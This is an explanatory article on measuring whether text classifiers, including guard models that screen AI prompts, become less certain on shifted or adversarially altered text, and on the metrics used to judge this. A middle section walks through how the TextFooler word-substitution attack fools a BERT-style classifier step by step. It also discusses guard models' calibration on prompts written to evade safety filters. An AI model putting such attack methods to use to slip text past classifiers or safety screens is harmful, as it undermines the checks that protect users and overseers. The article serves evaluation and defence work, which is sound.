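# Testing whether text classifiers become less certain on shifted and adversarial inputs

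## Uncertainty scores and the inputs they are tested on

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. It may mark a film review as positive or negative, assign a news story to a topic, or label a request to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Some start from a pretrained encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on labelled examples. Other classifiers are large language models that output the name of a class. These include guard models, which screen the prompts and responses of other AI systems.

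A text classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. Developers want confidence to be high on text like the training data and low on text that is unlike it or that someone has altered to fool the model. Researchers test this by running the same classifier on all three kinds of text and comparing its confidence on each.

### From logits to probabilities

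The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns $K$ logits into $K$ probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a review classifier produces a logit of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier predicts "positive" with confidence 0.88. Adding 10 to both logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. Raising the "positive" logit from 3 to 5 would increase the confidence to 0.98.

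A classifier's softmax probabilities always sum to one over its classes, so a sentiment classifier given a soup recipe still divides all the probability between "positive" and "negative". The exponential in softmax also magnifies small gaps between logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence mistakes to this exponential. When they fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits, its confidence was 91%.

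Temperature is a single number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. In the example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.98. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

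*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling a standard remedy for overconfidence. The method chooses the $T$ that makes the correct labels most likely on a held-out labelled set. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.0% to 4.1%. But the method assumes that the held-out set and the later inputs come from the same distribution. A temperature that suits film reviews may be quite wrong for tweets, and this error would not show up during fitting.

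A language model applies the same softmax to its whole vocabulary to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word). To use one as a classifier, developers commonly take only the logits of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and compute the softmax over those. Language models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. According to Mattei and Loureiro, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning (writing intermediate steps before the answer) can both worsen calibration.

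### The scores

An uncertainty score is any number that should be higher when a prediction is less trustworthy. The simplest is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, entropy and one minus the maximum probability rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes their rankings can differ. For example, the four-class predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), rounded, both have a value of 0.4 for one minus the maximum probability. Their entropies are 0.67 and 1.11, and the second is higher because the remaining probability is spread more widely. The difference seems small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the distance of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which decreases as entropy increases, and its detection results correlated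 highly with those of the maximum probability.

A third output score, the energy, is $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Unlike the softmax probabilities, it depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of (3, 1) and (13, 11) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −3.1 and −13.1.

Class probabilities alone can't show whether a classifier is uncertain because the evidence conflicts or because it is missing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) give the example of a classifier trained only on restaurant reviews. One sentence calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price. Another reads "Deep learning is data hungry." An overconfident classifier might call the second sentence positive with probability 0.99. A well-calibrated one would give both sentences 0.5, even though the first contains conflicting evidence and the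 second contains none. Hu and Khan therefore train a network to output an amount of evidence $\alpha_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and compute what they call vacuity, $K / \sum_k \alpha_k$. Conflicting evidence of (50, 50) has a vacuity of 0.02, while the minimum evidence of (1, 1) has a vacuity of 1. This method requires a special training procedure that also needs unrelated text as counterexamples.

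Papers throughout the literature distinguish uncertainty that comes from the data from uncertainty that comes from the model. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty; other papers call them data and model uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and further training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's parameters and can be reduced by using more data or several models. Estimating it requires varying the model and observing the predictions.

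One cheap way to do that is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Normally developers turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on yields an approximate measure of model uncertainty. The classifier processes the same text $N$ times with different neurons missing, and the score is the variance of the resulting probabilities, averaged over classes:

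$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (p_{kj} - \bar p_k)^2$$

Here $p_{kj}$ is the probability of class $k$ on pass $j$, and $\bar p_k$ is its mean over the passes. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses ten passes with a fifth of the neurons switched off. It adds a second score that masks random words of the input without changing the network, then averages one minus the probability of the original prediction. The paper calls this score data uncertainty, though it measures sensitivity to missing words more than ambiguity in the input, which is what the term usually means.

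An ensemble is the expensive version. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, from different random starting points and average their probabilities into $\bar p$. Their measure of disagreement is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

where $p_m$ is the output of network $m$ and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If two networks each give "positive" 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5 but the disagreement is 0.99. Entropy of the average cannot tell these cases apart.

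Distance scores ignore the predicted probabilities and ask how far a text lies from the training texts. On the way from words to logits, the network computes vectors called hidden representations. Let $\psi(x)$ be such a vector for text $x$, $\mu_c$ the mean vector of class $c$ over the training set, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that all classes share. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use

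$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\psi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\psi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives less weight to directions in which ordinary training texts vary a lot. A density score uses the same quantities. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class at every layer and takes the highest log-likelihood as the score.

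Density can also be estimated with a separate language model trained on the same kind of text as the classifier. This model assigns a probability to each token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. The perplexity over $n$ tokens, $\exp(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}))$, is high when these probabilities are low.

With a large language model, another option is to prompt for a label and a confidence percentage, which might produce "unsafe, 90%". The model generates that percentage as text, and no formula derives it from the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe", so the two numbers can differ.

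| Score | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One minus maximum probability, entropy | Class probabilities |
| Energy | Logits |
| Variance over dropout passes | Control over the network while it runs, many passes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Probabilities from several trained networks |
| Distance or density in hidden representations | Hidden vectors, statistics of the training set |
| Perplexity | The input text and a separate language model |
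| Confidence in words | Generated text only |

These requirements often determine which scores a company can use, regardless of how well the scores work. The company that trained a classifier can compute all of them, but a company that rents it over the internet and receives only a label can compute almost none. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compares eight methods that developers can add to a classifier after training. Four use the output layer, three need the hidden representations, and one needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the network's weights.

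### Familiar and shifted text

In-distribution text is held-out text from the same source as the training data, such as unseen reviews from the same website. Shifted text comes from a different source, and nobody wrote it to fool the model. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish background shifts from semantic shifts. In a background shift, the topic or style changes but the labels keep their meaning, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. Words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie". In a semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

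They give the distinction a mathematical form. Describe a text by semantic features $s$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $b$, which do not, and suppose that the two are independent. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(s \mid y)\, p(b \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

because $p(b \mid y) = p(b)$ is the same for every label and cancels. A classifier with perfect probabilities would therefore lose no confidence at all when only the background changes. Real classifiers do pick up background cues, so the cancellation is an idealisation. It is still a reason to expect confidence to react less to a new topic than to a new class, and to expect perplexity, which depends on every word, to react to both.

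How different a text must be to count as shifted is partly a matter of choice, so a single figure for "performance on shifted text" can hide differences between the kinds of shift tested. Chiang and Lee point out that two well-known collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, share their subject and labels but differ greatly in text length, so they can be counted as the same distribution or as different ones. Chiang and Lee treat every separate dataset as a shift. Baran and colleagues instead grade shifts by distance. For a classifier of news headlines, they treat headlines from unseen categories and tweets on similar topics as near, film and restaurant reviews as far, and text in other languages as wholly distinct. They also shuffle words at random within each news category, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentences.

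### How a word-substitution attack works

An adversarial example is an altered version $x^*$ of an ordinary text $x$. Yin and colleagues require that $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier's prediction, and that $x^*$ meet constraints on grammar and similarity to $x$. Their definition does not refer to the correct label, but researchers usually attack only texts that the classifier gets right, so a changed prediction is wrong if the text's meaning is preserved.

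*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, breaks each one into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. The best-known of these attacks is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker sends in text and sees only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores. An example with an invented review and invented numbers shows the steps.

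The review reads "A slow start, but the cast is superb and the ending is moving." The classifier gives "positive" 0.96.

1. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how much the probability of "positive" falls. Without "superb" it is 0.70, a fall of 0.26. Without "moving" it is 0.85, and without "slow" it rises to 0.98. Function words such as "the" drop out of the ranking, so "superb" comes first and "moving" second.
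2. For "superb" the attack looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It might find "excellent", "splendid", "grandiose" and "superbly".
3. "Superbly" is an adverb and fails the check on parts of speech. The attack puts each remaining word into the sentence, and a separate encoder scores how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Here all three pass the threshold.
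4. None of them flips the label. The attack keeps the one that hurts most, "grandiose", which brings "positive" down to 0.68, and goes on to "moving".
5. "Touching" leaves the probability at 0.66, but "shifting" cuts it to 0.44. The label is now "negative", with confidence 0.56, and the search stops.

If several replacement words would flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. TextFooler chooses its changes using the same confidence score that a defender hopes to use to detect the attack. Because it stops searching once the label flips, the classifier tends to have low confidence in the wrong label, which makes confidence-based scores look more effective than they are.

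The finished review, "A slow start, but the cast is grandiose and the ending is shifting", also shows how weak the constraints can be. Both new words passed the checks, but neither means quite the same as the word it replaced. Jin and colleagues report that human judges found TextFooler's output similar in meaning to the originals. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, however, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual substitutions from four attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

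### The assumption and the two uses

All these scores rely on the assumption that unfamiliar or manipulated text should raise uncertainty. For shifted data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say that a network should be highly uncertain on a completely different dataset because the inputs lie far from its training data. Yin and colleagues extend the idea to attacks, arguing that adversarial examples fall outside the region occupied by natural training texts, where models are typically uncertain. Both are expectations about how networks behave, which experiments can test. It is less clear that uncertainty should rise when a reader would still call the altered review positive.

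If the assumption holds, people can use uncertainty scores to flag texts from a different distribution than the training data and to catch wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems in 2016, but both can use the same mechanism. The operator sets a threshold $\theta$, accepts the prediction when the uncertainty score is below it, and otherwise rejects the input or passes it to a person, as in the document-processing system that Baran and colleagues describe. A lower threshold means more work for people and fewer unchecked predictions.

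With unseen classes, detecting odd inputs and detecting mistakes amount to the same task, since every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Under a background shift, the two tasks differ. Arora and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on short film reviews, and it correctly classified 93.8% of held-out film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses. A perfect detector of odd inputs would send all the Yelp reviews to a human reader, even though the model was wrong on them slightly less often than on the film reviews that the detector would let through.

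## What each metric measures

Whether an uncertainty score works depends on the metric. The common metrics measure four things: whether confidence changed, whether the probabilities match accuracy, whether a score separates altered inputs from clean ones, and whether it separates wrong answers from right ones.

An invented test with ten texts is small enough to work through by hand. A two-class review classifier labels five clean reviews and five other reviews that an attacker has altered. Its confidences are:

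| Reviews | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 0.98, 0.93, 0.91, 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Five altered | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.62, 0.58 |

Accuracy is 80% on the clean reviews and 40% on the altered ones. Two of the attacks failed, so the classifier still gave the right answer.

### Did confidence change?

The confidence drop is the mean confidence on clean text minus the mean confidence on altered text. With $c(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$, $n$ clean texts $x_i$ and $m$ altered texts $x^*_j$, it is

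$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c(x^*_j)$$

In the example, the drop in mean confidence is 0.86 − 0.76 = 0.10. A negative value means the classifier was more confident on the altered text. With $K$ classes, confidence can't go below $1/K$, so the largest possible drop is 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten. The change in mean entropy is mean entropy on altered text minus mean entropy on clean text, so a positive value again means the classifier became less certain. In the example, it is 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14.

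Neither metric needs correct labels, so an operator can compute both on live traffic. But an average drop of 0.10 could mean that every text lost 0.10, or that one text in five lost 0.50 and the rest lost nothing. A threshold might find the affected texts in the second case but miss nearly all of them in the first, because scores on clean reviews already range from 0.66 to 0.98, about three times the size of the drop.

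Temperature also affects the confidence drop, which shrinks toward zero at very high and very low temperatures. Comparing two classifiers' confidence drops therefore partly compares their temperatures.

### Do the probabilities match accuracy?

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. The calibration gap is a coarse check of this on one set of inputs:

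$$\text{gap} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Confidence minus accuracy is 0.06 on the clean reviews and 0.36 on the altered ones. It rises by 0.30 because accuracy falls by 0.40 and confidence by only 0.10. The classifier becomes far more overconfident even though its confidence falls, as hoped.

A gap of zero can hide large errors, because overconfidence on some texts cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this problem by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use the usual form, with $M$ bins of equal width:

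$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. For the ten reviews together, ECE is 0.21 with five bins and 0.32 with ten. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the calibration gap, and splitting bins never lowers it. Splitting has a smaller effect in large test sets, but ECE values from papers with different bins or sample sizes are still not strictly comparable.

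A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are uninformative. If it is right on 60% of texts and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help distinguish mistakes from correct answers. A classifier can also classify well and have a high ECE. Liu and colleagues found a guard model with an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on prompts written to get past safety measures.

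The Brier score and log loss need no bins. For $N$ texts, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class of text $i$ and 0 otherwise, they are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(\text{correct class})$$

Giving both classes equal probability every time would produce a Brier score of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69. (Some papers sum over only one of the two classes, which halves the Brier score.) On the clean reviews, the classifier has a Brier score of 0.19 and a log loss of 0.29. On the altered reviews, these rise to 0.68 and 1.09, both worse than the equal-probability scores. Log loss has no upper limit, and the wrong answer with confidence 0.96 accounts for 59% of the log loss on the altered reviews.

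Both metrics combine accuracy, calibration and ranking in one number, so a worse value doesn't show which of the three got worse. They also require probabilities, which rules out scores that don't come directly from the classifier's output, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. For example, a Brier score can't be computed for perplexity or distance in hidden representations.

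### Does the score separate altered inputs from clean ones?

Detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered input $x^*$ gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean input $x$, with ties counting half:

$$P\bigl(u(x^*) > u(x)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\bigl(u(x^*) = u(x)\bigr)$$

The ten reviews form 25 pairs of one altered and one clean review. The altered review has the lower confidence in 18 of them, so the detection AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A value below 0.5 would mean that the altered reviews tend to receive higher confidence than the clean ones.

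AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of altered texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Some papers fix the false positive rate, often at 10%, and report the true positive rate. Others fix the true positive rate at 95% and report the false positive rate. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.72. At a false positive rate of 20%, it flags one of the five clean reviews and three of the five altered ones, a true positive rate of 60%. To catch at least 95% of the altered reviews, it has to flag all five, including the one with confidence 0.96. That threshold also flags four of the five clean reviews, a false positive rate of 80%. This last figure depends almost entirely on the altered texts that the classifier is most confident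 about.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are altered, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall. For a random score, the AUPR is about the share of altered texts in the test set. An AUPR of 0.6 is therefore poor if half the texts are altered and excellent if one in a hundred is.

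F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

By analogy with AUROC, one might take 0.5 as its chance level on balanced data, but at a low false positive rate that is far too high. Suppose a test set has 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered texts, and a detector flags 10% of them at random. It flags about 100 of each. Its false positive rate and true positive rate are both 10%, its precision is 0.5, and

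$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.17$$

On balanced data, a detector with an F1 of 0.5 and a 10% false positive rate catches 37% of altered texts, nearly four times as many as random flagging at the same rate. Flagging every text gives a higher F1, 0.67, so F1 is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the false positive rate.

### Does the score separate wrong answers from right ones?

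Detection metrics don't measure whether the classifier's answers are right. Error-ranking AUROC uses the same formula as detection AUROC, but it compares wrong predictions with right ones instead of altered inputs with clean ones. The classifier gets four of the ten reviews wrong and six right, which makes 24 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 19 of these pairs, so the error-ranking AUROC is 0.79. This metric doesn't reflect how many errors there are, so a classifier that is wrong half the time scores 1.0 if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one.

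The risk-coverage curve includes the number of errors. Coverage is the share of predictions that the operator keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any loss function, so an operator can make some mistakes count more than others. To draw the curve, one sorts the predictions from most to least certain and computes the error rate among the first $k$, for every $k$. With $e_i = 1$ if the $i$-th prediction in this order is wrong and 0 if it is right,

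$$R(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(k)$$

For the ten reviews, the first answer is right and the second is wrong, so the risk rises from 0 to 0.50. It then falls to 0.14 with seven answers kept and rises to 0.40 with all ten. The AURC is 0.26, and lower is better. Ranking the answers at random would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. A perfect ranking would give 0.11, because high coverage includes some wrong answers.

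*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate for an operator who picks the coverage uniformly at random, but few operators choose it that way. An operator with enough staff to check a tenth of the traffic needs the risk-coverage curve's value at 90% coverage and can ignore its shape at 5%.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Each error counts in every $R(k)$ from its position onwards, and the divisor $k$ is small at the top of the list. In a list of 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle. In the example of the ten reviews, swapping the two most certain answers, so that the wrong one comes first, raises AURC from 0.26 to 0.36. Swapping the seventh and eighth, also a right answer and a wrong one, raises it only to 0.27.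 Both swaps lower the error-ranking AUROC by the same amount.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of errors kept by the number of *all* predictions, not just those kept. Averaging this "generalized risk" over coverage gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is accuracy and AUROC is the error-ranking kind. The result is a probability. If one draws two predictions at random, the second term is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by one half, and the first is half the chance that one is wrong, the other is right, and the wrong one is more certain.

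 For the ten reviews AUGRC is 0.13, and either swap raises it to 0.14.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one comparison, the method with lower accuracy and worse error ranking had the better AURC, because a few of the other method's 446 errors were made with very high confidence. The images behind those few errors turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Adversarial text can cause the same problem, since Hauser and colleagues concluded that most word substitutions change the text's meaning. If a substitution changes a review's meaning but the review keeps its old label, a confident correct answer may be counted as an error, and AURC magnifies that mistake.

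A value of 0.4 is worse than chance for AUROC and far better than chance for AUPR when attacks are rare. The table gives each metric's range and its value for an uninformative score.

| Metric | Range | Uninformative score | Does not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop | $1/K - 1$ to $1 - 1/K$ | 0 | Whether answers are right |
| Rise in mean entropy | $-\log K$ to $\log K$ | 0 | Whether answers are right |
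| Calibration gap | $1/K - 1$ to 1 | No fixed value | Order of the scores |
| ECE | 0 to 1 | No fixed value | Order of scores within a bin |
| Brier score | 0 to 2 | $1 - 1/K$ (equal probabilities) | Whether text was altered |
| Log loss | 0 upwards | $\log K$ (equal probabilities) | Whether text was altered |
| Detection AUROC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Whether answers are right |
| AUPR | 0 to 1 | Share of altered texts | Whether answers are right |
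| False positive rate at 95% true positives | 0 to 1 | 0.95 | Whether answers are right |
| True positive rate at 10% false positives | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | Whether answers are right |
| Error-ranking AUROC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Number of errors |
| AURC | 0 to 1 | Error rate | Calibration |
| AUGRC | 0 to 0.5 | Half the error rate | Calibration |

### How the test set changes the number

Most detection tests use equal numbers of clean and altered texts, but real traffic is rarely balanced this way. Suppose a detector catches 60% of altered texts at a 10% false positive rate. On balanced data, 86% of the texts it flags are altered. If only one text in a hundred is altered, that share falls to 6%. Precision, AUPR and F1 fall as altered texts become rarer, while AUROC and the false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

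AURC also depends on the balance of the classes. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, a guard model that labels every prompt "safe" is right on 99% of them, and its AURC is about 0.01 even if its confidence scores are random. A loss function that counts a missed unsafe prompt more heavily would expose this failure.

Researchers can report results on clean and altered text separately or pool them, and pooling can raise the error-ranking AUROC even when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group. For example, a classifier might give every clean text a confidence of 0.9 and get 90% of them right, and give every altered text 0.6 and get half of them right. The AUROC is 0.5 within each group because all the scores are tied, but it rises to 0.74 when equal numbers of the two are pooled. An operator whose traffic has this mix would benefit from that gain, but it comes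 entirely from telling the groups apart. If every input were altered, the confidence scores would not help the operator find errors.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) use both approaches in *CorrectGuard*, a study of whether a second model can predict a guard model's mistakes. They compute ECE and AUROC on each of 13 datasets and average the results, but pool all the texts for the risk-coverage curves. The datasets range from 400 to 6,000 texts, so the choice between averaging and pooling affects even the error rates. The three guard models' error rates range from 31% to 42% when averaged across datasets and from 33% to 44% when all texts are pooled.

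Keeping only successful attacks changes more, because every altered prediction is then wrong. On the altered texts alone, the calibration gap and ECE both equal mean confidence, and AURC is 1 whichever score is used. Error-ranking AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare with. Faulkner and colleagues leave datasets with only right or only wrong answers out of their AUROC average for this reason. If researchers then add clean texts that the classifier got right, the wrong answers are exactly the altered texts, so detection AUROC and error-ranking AUROC are identical. Such a test can't show whether a score detects mistakes or only odd wording. Including failed attacks could show this, because they are oddly worded texts that the classifier got right. Excluding the two failed attacks from the ten reviews also increases the measured drop in confidence from 0.10 to 0.14.

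### When the metrics disagree

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, report a case from image classification, not text, where two error-ranking metrics move in opposite directions. They used standard adversarial training, or training on attacked images, for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They tested it on clean images and under two attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. AutoAttack combines several attack methods, and PGD-20 takes 20 steps in directions that increase the network's error. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

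| | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.9 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Error-ranking AUROC | 83.6 | 96.1 | 75.9 |
| AURC | 5.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| AUGRC | 4.1 | 14.4 | 17.4 |

Under AutoAttack, error-ranking AUROC improved from 83.6 to 96.1, while AURC worsened from 5.2 to 18.7. The two terms of the AUGRC formula explain the conflict. The ranking term fell from 2.4 to 1.0, but the accuracy term rose from 1.6 to 13.5. The network became better at ordering its answers but made nearly three times as many mistakes, so an operator who kept all or nearly all of its answers would be much worse off.

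PGD-20 caused fewer errors than AutoAttack but produced worse values on all three uncertainty metrics. Much of this is probably due to the images each attack returns. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when every attack on it fails, so the network's confidence in its correct predictions stays the same. PGD-20 alters every image, which lowers confidence in correct predictions, and it can keep altering an image after the predicted label has changed, which raises confidence in wrong ones.

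The figures from a related experiment by Sournac and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that, under attack, uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions. One network, trained with a method called TRADES-AWP, had an average error-ranking AUROC of 93 under attack, against 79 on clean images. It could keep only 26% of its predictions under AutoAttack at a 5% error rate, but its accuracy under attack was about 52%, so even a perfect ranking could have kept no more than 55%.

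## Why a calibration gap does not settle whether uncertainty is useful

A classifier that becomes more overconfident on altered text may still be much less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Its confidence may also be unrelated to whether it is right, or even higher when it is wrong. The calibration gap can be identical in all three cases, as we can show exactly with an invented four-class classifier.

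On 100 clean inputs its confidence is always 0.92, and 90 answers are right. On 100 altered inputs it gets 50 right, with a mean confidence of 0.70. The calibration gap has therefore grown from 0.02 to 0.20. Three quite different models fit this description:

- Model A gives every altered input a confidence of 0.70.
- Model B gives its right answers 0.90 and its wrong answers 0.50.
- Model C gives its right answers 0.50 and its wrong answers 0.90.

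| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, altered inputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Detection AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ECE, altered inputs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Error-ranking AUROC, altered inputs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Error-ranking AUROC, all 200 inputs | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Detection is perfect for all three because every altered input has a confidence below 0.92. But only B's confidence helps find the mistakes among the altered inputs.

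The algebra behind this is short. Let $a$ be the accuracy on altered inputs, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ the mean confidence on right and wrong answers. Then

$$\text{gap} = a\,\mu_r + (1-a)\,\mu_w - a$$

For a given accuracy, the gap determines a weighted average of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ but not their difference, which is 0 for A, 0.40 for B and −0.40 for C.

ECE depends on more than the average, yet A still scores better than B. B is underconfident by 0.10 on its right answers and overconfident by 0.50 on its wrong ones, and ECE counts both errors. A is underconfident by 0.30 on its right answers and overconfident by 0.70 on its wrong ones, but both kinds of answer fall in the same bin, so most of the error cancels. In effect, A scores better because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

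Pooling the clean and altered inputs hides the failures of A and C. The 200 inputs produce 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which gives 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 4,500 of these pairs, the right answer is on clean text and the wrong one is on altered text, and all three models order these pairs correctly. Only 2,500 pairs compare two altered inputs. C orders all of them incorrectly but still scores 0.59 on the pooled inputs, which a reader might take for a weak but usable signal.

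Suppose an operator accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.80 and sends the rest to a reviewer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong answers among them | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Answers sent to the reviewer | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers among them | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With C, the reviewer checks 50 answers and finds nothing to correct, while 50 successful attacks go through.

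### Keeping only the successful attacks

Papers that report only successful attacks omit the information needed to distinguish these models. Suppose the classifier got all 100 texts right before the attacker altered them, so that every wrong answer is a successful attack. If researchers discard the 50 failed attacks, the gap is $\mu_w$, which is at least $1/K$, or 0.25 with four classes and 0.5 with two. Even a classifier that gave all classes equal probability on every successful attack would look badly overconfident.

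Dropping the failed attacks always raises the gap. If a share $\sigma$ of attacks succeed, the increase is

$$\mu_w - \bigl[\sigma\mu_w - (1-\sigma)(1-\mu_r)\bigr] = (1-\sigma)(1 + \mu_w - \mu_r)$$

This is positive whenever some attacks fail, because $\mu_w$ is above zero and $\mu_r$ is at most one. The gap of 0.20 becomes 0.70 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.90 for C. These gaps also ignore how often attacks succeed. A classifier fooled by only 5% of attacks, with a confidence of 0.70 each time, has the same gap as A.

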